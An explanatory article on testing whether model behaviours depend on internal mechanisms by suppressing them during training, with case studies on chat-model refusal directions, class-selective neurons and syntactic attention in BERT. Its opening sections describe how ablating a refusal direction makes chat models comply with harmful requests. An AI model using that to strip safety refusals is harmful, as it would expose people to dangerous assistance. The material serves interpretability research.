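# Training models with a suspected mechanism suppressed to test whether safe behaviour depends on it

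## What the test asks and what its results can mean

Training-time suppression tests claims about how a neural network produces a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or telling the truth. Researchers find a pattern inside the network that seems to produce the behaviour, train a network while suppressing that pattern, and check whether the behaviour appears anyway. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of AI models as well as their answers. A more common test in that field removes the pattern from an already trained model.

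Chat models' refusal of harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, is a concrete example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) located a "refusal direction" inside each of 13 open chat models. They called it "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal, because removing it made the models comply with harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If someone now trains such a model so that its refusal direction stays inactive, and the model still refuses, was the direction needed?

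Something close to this happened when Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed refusal directions from chat models during further training while still rewarding refusal. The models learned to refuse through other mechanisms. This result and the earlier one can both be true, because "needed" means something different in each.

### Inside a language model

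A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a chat model works by predicting the next token again and again. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the current list and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

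h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h is the residual stream and h′_ℓ is the stream just after the attention step. That step consists of several attention heads working side by side. For each token, a head assigns weights to positions in the text and brings over information from them in proportion to those weights. The other step, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list separately. Since every component adds to one shared sum, two components can supply the same information, and a later one can make up for an earlier one.

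The numbers in the stream, called activations, change with every input. A list h of d activations is a vector in d-dimensional space. If r is a vector of length 1, the product rᵀh measures how far h points along the direction of r. Interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to such a direction. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others. They also describe the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and deleting one also affects those that overlap with it.

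The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations on harmful requests, average them on harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier, to detect a concept in the activations. A third method, which needs no labelled data, is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Its standard training objective is to minimise ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the activation, D is the dictionary, z lists how much of each entry to use, and the last term pushes most of those amounts to zero. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

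A probe can read a concept accurately from a direction that the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that this happens with ordinary least-squares probes because they amplify directions in which the activations barely vary and which correlate with the concept by accident. If such a direction were suppressed, the safe behaviour would survive, but this would show only that the probe had found the wrong direction, not that the behaviour is independent of the concept.

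It therefore helps to distinguish a signature from a mechanism. A signature is a measurable internal pattern, such as a direction, a set of features or a pattern of attention, that someone proposes as the mark of a mechanism. The mechanism is the computation that produces the behaviour. The signature may be part of that computation, a by-product of it, or only a sign that it is running. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that equally important structures in other layers may go unnoticed.

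A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed once training ends. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. Gradient descent calculates which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves the weights slightly that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Runs with different random seeds start from different weights or use the data in a different order, so they can end with different weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works.

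### Removing a signature and holding it down

Inference-time ablation removes the signature from a finished model while it runs, with no further training. For a direction r, the experimenter replaces every activation h with

h − r rᵀh,

which deletes the part of h that lies along r and leaves the rest. In two dimensions, with r = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and every token. They also show that one can edit the weights so that no component ever writes along r, with exactly the same effect. That edit still counts as ablation, because the model has no chance to learn anything afterwards. For an attention head, the equivalent is to replace its output with zeros or with its average output.

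Training-time suppression holds the signature down while the model learns. Its general form adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · S(θ).

Here θ stands for all the weights, L_task is the ordinary loss, S measures how strongly the signature is present, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used this form on BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. Their S adds up the attention between grammatically connected words. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, did the same for image classifiers, with an S that measures how much more strongly single units respond to one class of image than to the others. In both cases, changing the coefficient's sign turns the penalty into a bonus, so the experimenter can promote the signature as well as suppress it. (Leavitt and Morcos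 put a minus sign before their coefficient, so negative values suppress.) S has to be differentiable with respect to the weights, because gradient descent uses the slope of S to adjust them.

A second variant uses no penalty and instead removes the signature in the forward pass, the computation from input to output. Coalson and Hong collect the refusal directions they have found so far, compute a matrix Q whose columns span them, and replace each activation h with h − QQᵀh whenever the model processes a harmful training prompt. They then compute the loss on the damaged model's answer. Removal along the chosen directions is complete from the first step, and there is no λ to tune. However, as the weights change, the direction that carried refusal at the start may stop carrying it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that updating the direction continually during fine-tuning gave unstable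 results, so its method uses one direction computed beforehand. Coalson and Hong work in rounds. At the start of each round they look for a new direction, which they remove along with all the earlier ones.

The third variant withholds the training signal that builds the signature. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, wanted a language model that learned as little as possible about copying from earlier text. Their rule looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens. If the pair (x_{j−1}, x_j) has already occurred in the passage, the prediction of x_j does not count towards the loss. When "Mr Patel" turns up twice, for instance, the model gets no credit for predicting the second "Patel". The loss is then an average over the set U of positions that remain,

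L = −(1/|U|) Σ_{t∈U} log p(x_t | x_{<t}),

and it leaves out 31.7% of the training tokens. Nothing here acts on the signature directly, so the experimenter has to measure afterwards how much of it formed. In this case the attention heads that do the copying became fewer and weaker but did not vanish.

### Two senses of "necessary"

B(θ) is how reliably a model with weights θ shows the behaviour, for example the share of harmful requests it refuses. A signature is necessary in a finished model if B is high for that model and drops when the signature is removed. Barez and colleagues define necessity this way in their appendix, where a component is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. The test of the refusal direction found it necessary in this sense.

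A signature S is necessary for learning a behaviour B under a given training process if no run of that process ends with B high when S is kept low throughout. The process includes the architecture, the starting weights, the data, the objective and the length of the run.

Ablation cannot settle the second claim. Leavitt and Morcos observe that it shows only what happens when a neuron is removed from a network "whose training process assumed the presence of that neuron". They add that it can mislead even about the finished network, because deleting one copy of an important property may do little if the network has others. Chen and colleagues worry about the opposite error. A component can be so entangled with others that removing it breaks the model, even though a model that had never had it would work well. Barez and colleagues apply the distinction to the copying heads just mentioned. Removing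 one from the final model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that checkpoint (one saved state of the weights), but not whether the formation of such heads caused the ability to develop.

### What survival proves and what failure proves

A claim that a mechanism is necessary for learning applies to every run of a process, so one good counterexample refutes it. If the signature stayed low and the behaviour still appeared, the process can do without the signature. A penalty may fail to provide such a counterexample, because it may be too weak or may lower the measurement while the underlying pattern continues in another form. If the experimenter instead removes directions in the forward pass, they are absent only while the removal is switched on, so it has to stay on when the behaviour is tested.

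If safe behaviour survives training with the signature suppressed, the original model may still have depended on the signature, because the two models have different weights and may produce the same behaviour by different means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about ablation, with refusal as its example. If changing activations changes refusal, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not the claim that someone has found *the* refusal mechanism. Likewise, a suppression experiment supports a claim about what a training process can produce, but provides little evidence about how any model outside the experiment works.

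The details of the training process also limit what survival refutes. Coalson and Hong began with models that already refused, and the refusals in their training data came from those same models before any intervention. The models therefore learned the new mechanism from examples produced with the old one. The result is strong evidence that fine-tuning can rebuild refusal without the original direction, but the experiment does not test whether a model could learn to refuse without ever having formed such a direction.

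When the behaviour fails to appear, the evidence is weaker. A failed run shows that this process, with this λ, data, training length and seed, did not produce the behaviour. A longer run or a richer dataset might have. Chen and colleagues conclude from the damage in their suppressed models that syntactic attention "is necessary for the development of grammatical capabilities". The conclusion rests on three seeds per condition and the first 300,000 steps of training. It is a reasonable finding about how BERT normally learns grammar, but it cannot rule out that a suppressed model would learn grammar more slowly in another way.

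The penalty may also have caused the damage in some way other than by suppressing the signature. For example, a penalty on attention between related words may disrupt an attention head that was doing something else with those words. The usual safeguard is a matched control, a training run with the same kind and amount of interference aimed at an irrelevant or random target.

Running both tests on the same signature gives four possible outcomes:

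| After removal from the finished model | After suppression during training | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour lost | Behaviour survives | The finished model relied on the signature, and training can build a substitute |
| Behaviour lost | Behaviour lost | Both kinds of necessity remain possible, and so does damage from the penalty |
| Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives | The signature is a by-product, or one of several routes |
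| Behaviour survives | Behaviour lost | The signature helps only during learning, or the finished model has spare copies, or the penalty did the damage |

### Whether training still rewards the behaviour

The meaning of any of these results depends on what the loss contains. Coalson and Hong paired 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and computed the loss on those refusals while the known directions were absent, so every training step pushed the model towards refusing by whatever means remained. This kind of test shows whether training can find a substitute for the suppressed mechanism when the loss directly rewards refusal. If refusal survives, the test does not show whether the same substitute would have formed without that pressure.

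Someone could instead fine-tune a chat model on cooking recipes, with a penalty on the refusal direction and no data about harmful requests. If the model then stopped refusing, the direction might have been indispensable. But fine-tuning on recipes might itself have removed refusal, as fine-tuning on unrelated material can, or another route might have been available that nothing in the loss favoured building. A second run on the same recipes without the penalty would show whether fine-tuning alone removes refusal, but not whether another route was available. If the model kept refusing despite the penalty, that result would be more informative than if training had rewarded refusal. With no pressure to rebuild refusal, the model probably had another route already or never depended much on the direction.

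The experiment by Şahin and colleagues contains both situations. Training no longer gave most of the reward for copying from earlier text, and the model's ability to copy fell sharply. We would expect roughly this result whatever role the copying heads play, so it is mainly a check that the intervention worked. The informative result comes from tasks in which the model must learn a rule from examples and give an answer that appears nowhere in the text, such as naming the capital of a new country. The remaining training tokens could still reward whatever these tasks require, and the model could still do them.

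### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how the two tests can disagree. It receives the same number x through two inputs and has to output y = x. Its prediction is

ŷ = w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x.

If x has mean zero and variance 1, the mean squared error is (1 − w₁ − w₂)². Any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect model. The slope of the error is the same for both weights, −2(1 − w₁ − w₂), so gradient descent always moves them by equal amounts. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.5.

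Treat w₁ as the signature. Setting it to zero in the finished model leaves ŷ = 0.5x and raises the error from 0 to 0.25, so w₁ looks necessary. In the finished model it is, since half of the output passes through it. Now train again from zero with a penalty on w₁:

L = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λw₁².

For any λ above zero, the minimum is at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, where both the error and the penalty are zero, so w₁ was not necessary for learning. The growth of w₂ from 0.5 to 1 is compensation, a change of weights during training that restores the behaviour by a route the penalty does not cover. Neither test is wrong, because the ablation describes the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) and the suppression run produced a different model, with weights (0, 1).

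The ablation result also depends on where training began. Both weights always move by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes. A run that starts at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and removing w₁ raises the error by 0.49, almost half the error of a model that always outputs zero. A run that starts at −0.5 and 0.5 ends at 0 and 1, and removing w₁ does not change the error. All these models make identical predictions, even though the apparent importance of w₁ differs between them.

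Removing the reward also changes the outcome. If training continues from the finished model (0.5, 0.5) with the error term dropped from the loss and only the penalty λw₁² kept, w₁ shrinks to zero while w₂ stays at 0.5, because nothing pushes it upward. The error is then 0.25, the same as after ablation. An experimenter who saw only that number might conclude that w₁ is indispensable, even though w₂ could have fully replaced it.

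Removal in the forward pass behaves differently again. If training starts from (0.5, 0.5) and deletes the contribution of w₁ at every step, w₂ rises to 1, but w₁ receives no gradient and stays at 0.5, so the signature remains in the weights throughout. The model has zero error while the removal is on. When it is switched off, the output becomes 1.5x and the error returns to 0.25.

Penalty strength matters most when the model has no substitute for the suppressed mechanism. Without the second input, w₁ is the only route from x to y, and the penalized loss (1 − w₁)² + λw₁² is smallest at w₁ = 1/(1 + λ), where the error is (λ/(1 + λ))². At λ = 0.1 the error is below 0.01 and the behaviour seems to survive, but only because the penalty has barely reduced w₁, which is still 0.91. At λ = 9 the weight falls to 0.1 and the error rises to 0.81. Without a measurement of w₁, the run with the weak penalty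 would look like a counterexample to the claim that the behaviour depends on w₁.

Stopping training too early can mislead in the other direction. If the second input is restored at a tenth of its strength, it carries 0.1x, and w₂ has to reach 10 to fit the task without w₁. With w₁ held at zero throughout and a step size of 0.1, the error is still 0.92 after 20 steps, whereas with a full-strength second input it would be about 0.0001. With the weaker input, the error is about 0.0003 after 2,000 steps. Someone who stopped at step 20 would wrongly report that the model cannot learn the task without w₁.

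## Class-selective neurons in image classifiers: suppressed, and accuracy survives

An early, clear example of training-time suppression is a 2020 study of image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Many neurons in these networks are class-selective, meaning that they respond much more strongly to one class than to the others, and researchers often cited such neurons to explain how a network recognises a class. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, and accuracy mostly held up. Their small convolutional networks have little in common with a chat model, but the study is still a useful example because Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had merely moved somewhere the penalty could not detect.

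### The dispute over ablation

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from trained networks and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a convolutional network, a unit is a feature map, the output of one learned filter applied across the whole image. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a convolutional network for CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network.

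Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They tested a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40% on average, while removing random units changed almost nothing. The two findings are compatible because a large loss on a few classes barely changes an average over 365.

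Other ablation studies gave mixed results. In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to importance across a whole network. But when they removed many units in sequence within a single layer, selectivity was associated with better performance. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found that deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance and deleting non-selective ones reduced it, yet networks with both kinds performed best.

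Leavitt and Morcos thought these conflicts might be explained by the limits of ablation, including that redundant units can hide a unit's importance. Ablation is also imprecise for this question because it removes everything a unit contributes, whereas a penalty keeps every unit and changes only how the units respond.

### The index and the knob

For each unit, the selectivity index starts from the unit's average activation on each class:

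SI = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max + ε).

Here μ_max is the highest of the class averages, μ_−max is the average over all the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero when a unit never responds. Activations in these networks are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit whose average response is the same for every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 2/4 = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues had already warned that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, so a low score does not mean the unit carries no class information.

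Leavitt and Morcos added the index to the ordinary training loss:

loss = −Σ_c y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI, where μ_SI = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U) Σ_u SI_u.

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c. The second contains the mean selectivity μ_SI, averaged over the U units in each layer and then over the L layers. Averaging within layers first stops the deeper layers, which have more units, from dominating. The one adjustable parameter, α, suppresses selectivity when negative and promotes it when positive. Leavitt and Morcos excluded the output layer from the penalty because a classifier's outputs have to be class-selective.

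### What happened to accuracy

They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They also trained ResNet20 and a network modelled on VGG16, an older design, on CIFAR10. They repeated training 20 times for each setting of α, using different random seeds.

| Network and data | Cut in mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
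| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR10 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |

The version that Leavitt and Morcos published in 2021 adds ResNet50, a deeper network, with five seeds per setting. ResNet50's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose by about 1%. But in ResNet18, very strong penalties (α beyond −3.5) reduced accuracy below its ordinary level. At α = −3.5, mean selectivity was 0.10, compared with 0.35 in ordinary training.

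Promoting selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest positive setting, α = 0.1, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet20, it also left many units permanently inactive, which could have caused the drop in accuracy by itself. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the runs with an activation function that prevents this, and most of the drop remained.

Rewarding and penalizing selectivity had opposite effects on accuracy, so the change in accuracy does not come merely from adding an extra term to the loss. But without a matched control, the 2-point gain in ResNet18 might reflect a general benefit of regularization. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized a closely related measure of how well single units separate classes, accuracy did not improve. The title's claim that selectivity is harmful is therefore less secure than the claim that networks can do without most of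 it. The second claim needs no matched control, because networks with low selectivity still classified well, whatever else the penalty did to them.

The result also varied with depth. Applying the penalty to only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and hardly changed ResNet20's. Applying it to only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Suppressing selectivity seems less harmful to accuracy in early layers than in layers close to the output.

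### Had the selectivity moved?

A network can lower the index while staying almost as selective, for example by adding a constant to a unit's activations. If a unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else averages 103 and 101 instead, its index falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, and the next layer can subtract the 100. Two of the paper's additional measurements are evidence against this explanation. Precision is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Adding a constant doesn't change which images activate the unit most, yet precision fell along with the index. The related measure mentioned above, d′, divides the gap between class averages by the spread of the activations, so adding a constant cannot lower it. Penalizing d′ directly reduced it with only modest effects on accuracy.

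A network could also spread its selectivity over several units. Suppose unit u₁ averages 3 on cats and 1 on dogs, and u₂ averages 1 on cats and 3 on dogs. Each unit has an index of 0.5. The combination 3u₁ − u₂ averages 8 on cats and 0 on dogs, so its index is 1, and a later layer can use this combination as easily as a single unit. Leavitt and Morcos call this moving selectivity "off-axis" and tested for it in two ways.

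The first test compares whole layers by canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given two networks' activations on the same images, CCA finds the linear combinations in each that correlate best with each other, and converts the correlations into a distance. The distance is zero if one layer's activations are a rotation of the other's, or any other reversible linear transformation of them. The test had three steps:

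1. They measured the distance between every pair of the 20 networks trained with the same penalty. These 190 distances show how much networks differ because of their random seeds.
2. They measured the distance between each of those networks and each of 20 ordinary ones, which gives 400 more.
3. They compared the two sets. If the penalty had only rotated the representation, the distances should be about equal.

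The distances to ordinary networks were larger at every setting in ResNet20, and at every setting except the weakest in ResNet18. They also grew with the strength of the penalty. The suppressed networks therefore seem to differ from ordinary ones by more than a rotation, but CCA cannot show whether the difference lies in their selectivity. The baseline also leaves out how much ordinary networks differ among themselves.

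The second test looks for the hidden selectivity directly. For each layer, let A be the table of activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Leavitt and Morcos searched for a square matrix W that minimises

1 − SI(AW), subject to WᵀW = I,

where each column of W defines one combination of units and SI is the mean index over all the combinations. The constraint forces the combinations to be at right angles to each other. Without it, every column would settle on the single most selective direction. In the cat and dog example, the second combination has to be u₁ + 3u₂, which averages 6 on cats and 10 on dogs and has an index of only 0.25. They fitted W on one set of images and measured the index on another.

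The best combinations of units were more selective than single units, as one would expect, but their selectivity fell too as the penalty grew stronger. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the recoverable selectivity stayed about the same at every penalty strength. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to those layers being close to the output.

Together the tests make it unlikely that the networks kept all their selectivity and just rotated it, but they leave other possibilities open. Leavitt and Morcos call the second result an upper bound, but W comes from a numerical search that may miss better combinations. The score is also averaged over a layer, so a few highly selective combinations among many unselective ones would barely raise it.

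Both the index and the search also depend on class averages, but a network can encode a class without any difference in averages. Suppose two units are each active on half of all cat images and half of all dog images. On cat images they are either both active or both inactive, and on dog images exactly one is active. The average activation of each unit, and of any linear combination of the two, is then the same for cats and dogs. The index is therefore zero, but a later layer with a non-linear step can still separate the classes perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that correlations between units may help in roughly this way.

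### What the networks could do without

Suppression removed much of the preference of single units for single classes, but the ResNet18 still picked the right class out of 200 more than half the time, so it still carried class information. Removing a concept from a network altogether is a different and harder task. The experiment also did not reduce selectivity to exactly zero without lowering accuracy, so a small amount may still be necessary.

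Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge that networks trained under the penalty may learn different solutions from ordinary networks. The bed unit that Zhou and colleagues removed helped their network recognise bedrooms, even if another network could learn to do so without such a unit.

A network with suppressed selectivity can match an ordinary one on test accuracy and still behave differently on altered images. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with less selectivity were more robust to naturalistic changes to images but less robust to adversarial changes, which are designed to cause errors.

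*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), by the same authors, draws a wider lesson, citing single-neuron studies as an example of research that relies more on intuition than on testable hypotheses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also calls for falsifiability and judges that causal methods come closer to it, although they often lack a stable unit to intervene on and clear criteria for success.

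### A later objection about timing

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), a group that included both original authors, investigated why networks learn selectivity if it is dispensable. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they trained ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset and found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then drops over the next few. Removing selective units from those layers did more damage early in training than later, but removing random units did even more damage at every stage.

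They then penalized selectivity in those layers with α = −20, far beyond the range the original networks had tolerated. Accuracy was impaired and did not recover within 60 epochs if the penalty began at the start of training, but it was close to normal if the penalty began after one to five epochs. A much weaker penalty, α = −1, had little effect even when applied from the start, which fits the 2020 results.

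Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity is necessary during a critical early period, but one of their runs counts against a strict reading of that claim. When they applied the strong penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so missing the early peak delayed learning without preventing it. The damage lasted only when the strong penalty began at the start and stayed on. The networks may need selectivity to start learning, or a penalty that strong may overwhelm the classification signal while the weights are still close to random. A matched control, applied from the first step, would help separate the two explanations.

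## Syntactic attention in BERT: suppressed, and grammar suffers

Image classifiers kept most of their accuracy when a training penalty suppressed class selectivity. But when Chen and colleagues used a similar penalty to suppress attention between grammatically related words in the language model BERT, the resulting models were worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers concluded that this attention is necessary for learning grammar. That may not follow if the penalty also changed the models in other ways.

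### Attention that follows grammar

Linguists can describe a sentence by linking each word to a parent, the word it modifies or depends on. In "builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". If "nests" is blanked out, both of the other words help BERT predict it. Clark and colleagues showed in 2019 that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in such links, for example by connecting nouns to their adjectives or verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this tendency syntactic attention structure. It forms in ordinary training, although nothing in the training text marks the links.

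To measure it, they treat attention as a guess about grammar. If α_ij is the weight that a head gives to word j when it processes word i, the head's guess for the parent of word i is

argmax_j max(α_ij, α_ji),

which is the word with the strongest attention to or from word i. For each type of link, such as adjective to noun, they pick the head that guesses best. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words whose parent these heads find. A head that always attended to the next word would also link "ugly" to "nests", so part of the score may come from attention to neighbouring words, whatever their grammar.

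For grammatical ability itself they used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ just enough to make one of them unacceptable, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". BERT does not directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so Chen and colleagues blank out each token in turn and add up the log probabilities of the correct tokens:

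PLL(x) = Σ_i log P(x_i | all the other tokens).

The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total. Guessing would score 0.5.

In ordinary training, UAS jumps during a steep fall in the loss that lasts 20,000 to 30,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy starts to rise sharply soon afterwards. This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention pattern, but both could depend on something else that develops first, so Chen and colleagues intervened.

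### The syntactic regularizer

Their penalty needs to know which words are related, so they ran an automatic parser over the training text. The loss is then

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ_i Σ_{x_j ∈ D(x_i)} γ(x_i, x_j),

γ(x_i, x_j) = max_{h,l} α_ij + max_{h,l} α_ji.

L_MLM is the ordinary loss for filling in blanks, D(x_i) is the set of words whose parent is x_i, and the maximum is over every head h in every layer l. A positive λ suppresses attention between related words and a negative λ promotes it. If the strongest attention from "nests" to "builds" in any head is 0.6, and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3, the pair contributes 0.9. With λ = 0.001, 400 such pairs add 0.36 to the loss, compared with an ordinary loss of about 1.8 in a trained model.

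Because the penalty uses the maximum across heads, a model cannot avoid it by moving the pattern to a spare head. It has to weaken direct attention between related words in every head, but it can still pass information through a third word. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the penalty covers attention between "keys" and "are", but not between "keys" and "cabinet" or between "cabinet" and "are", because parsers of this kind make "to" the parent of "cabinet". Information that the subject is plural could therefore reach the verb through "cabinet".

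### What happened to grammar

The table gives averages over the three seeds per condition at 100,000 and 300,000 steps, with standard errors for BLiMP. GLUE tests each model on a set of language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.

| Training | Loss, 100K | GLUE, 100K | BLiMP, 100K | Loss, 300K | GLUE, 300K | BLiMP, 300K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
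| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

Suppression lowered BLiMP accuracy by 0.07 at 100,000 steps, about twice the standard error of the difference. The suppressed models still scored above chance, which is 0.5. Their margin over chance was about 70% of the ordinary models' margin at 100,000 steps and about half of it at 300,000. That margin may not all reflect grammar, since a model can judge some sentence pairs by which words tend to occur together.

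The suppressed models are also worse language models in general, but this does not seem to fully explain their low BLiMP scores. After 300,000 steps, their loss on filling in blanks was 1.76, almost the same as the ordinary models' 1.77 after 100,000 steps, and their GLUE score was nearly the same too. Their BLiMP accuracy was still only 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary models.

Chen and colleagues write that certain capabilities depend on syntactic attention, although "the model eventually discovers alternative ways to represent some of them". This recovery appears in the average GLUE score, which rose from 0.69 to 0.73, but not in the average BLiMP score. "Necessary" is therefore too strong if it means that no grammar develops without the pattern. The data better fit the weaker claim that models learn less grammar in 300,000 steps when the penalty is on.

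### The alternative strategy

The suppressed models improved sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than the ordinary ones, and briefly had the lowest loss of any model. Chen and colleagues call this the alternative strategy onset. They infer that syntactic attention normally competes with some other way of predicting words, and that this other way develops sooner when the penalty suppresses syntactic attention.

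To find out what the other strategy is, Chen and colleagues cut short segments from 1,000 documents, masked one token in each, and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Suppressed models improved first on the longest segments and later on shorter ones, while ordinary models improved on all lengths at about the same time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the suppressed models rely more on the wider context than on local structure, somewhat like a model that ignores word order. However, the longest context was only about ten tokens, and they saved checkpoints less often while the ordinary models were improving, so they may have missed a similar sequence in those models.

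Attention in the suppressed models also depended less on distance, and the nearest words no longer received most of it. This suggests that the penalty reduced attention to nearby words in general. Many related words are adjacent, as "ugly" and "nests" are, so a model that attends less from one to the other may lose word order and fixed phrases along with grammar. The paper is inconsistent about whether attention was more or less concentrated on a few words than usual (the text reports higher entropy and the figure caption lower), so that measurement adds little.

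### When the penalty ends

In another series of runs, Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention with λ = 0.001 and then set λ to zero at a chosen step. The outcome depended on where that step fell relative to the alternative strategy onset:

- When the penalty ended well before the onset, for example at step 3,000, syntactic attention formed sooner than in ordinary training and its rise was larger. At 100,000 steps the loss was slightly better than usual.
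- When it ended during the transition, the models were the worst of the series on loss, GLUE and BLiMP. Among the 13 categories of BLiMP, only ellipsis was an exception.
- When it ended after the transition, the sharp rise in UAS never came. The models were worse than ordinary ones, but better than those released in the middle.

Models released from the penalty later had less time to train without it before step 100,000. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the models 50,000 steps after each one's release, and the overall pattern was the same.

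They suggest that a sudden change in the objective is especially harmful while a model is reorganising, but they do not show why. One possibility is that a model released from the penalty early has not yet settled into either strategy, while one released late has a working substitute and would gain little by replacing it. A model released in between would already have begun to settle into a strategy, but would not yet have a working substitute. The same penalty at the same strength produced a slightly better, slightly worse or much worse model depending on when it stopped, so a suppression experiment that tries only one schedule may be misleading.

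The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a critical period, a stage at which a network must learn something or lose the chance. The introduction says the alternative transition seems to end such a period. An appendix says the early phase would not count as one, because models learn syntactic attention as soon as the penalty allows it. Another appendix reports that the benefit of brief suppression is no longer significant by 300,000 steps. The runs do show that syntactic attention can miss its usual start without lasting harm, and that long suppression blocked its abrupt appearance for as long as the experiment lasted.

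Chen and colleagues also point out that whenever they made UAS rise earlier or later in training, BLiMP accuracy rose after it. This is better evidence than seeing the same order without changing the timing. But ending the penalty also allows every other use of attention between related words, so grammatical ability could depend on one of those instead.

### Why not just remove the heads?

In 2019, Voita and colleagues had already found that pruning the specialised heads from finished models does more damage than pruning others. Chen and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the heads are useful, because the pruned heads may just be entangled with the rest of the network. A structure can form early, stop being useful and still be hard to remove. They call such a structure vestigial, like the human tailbone.

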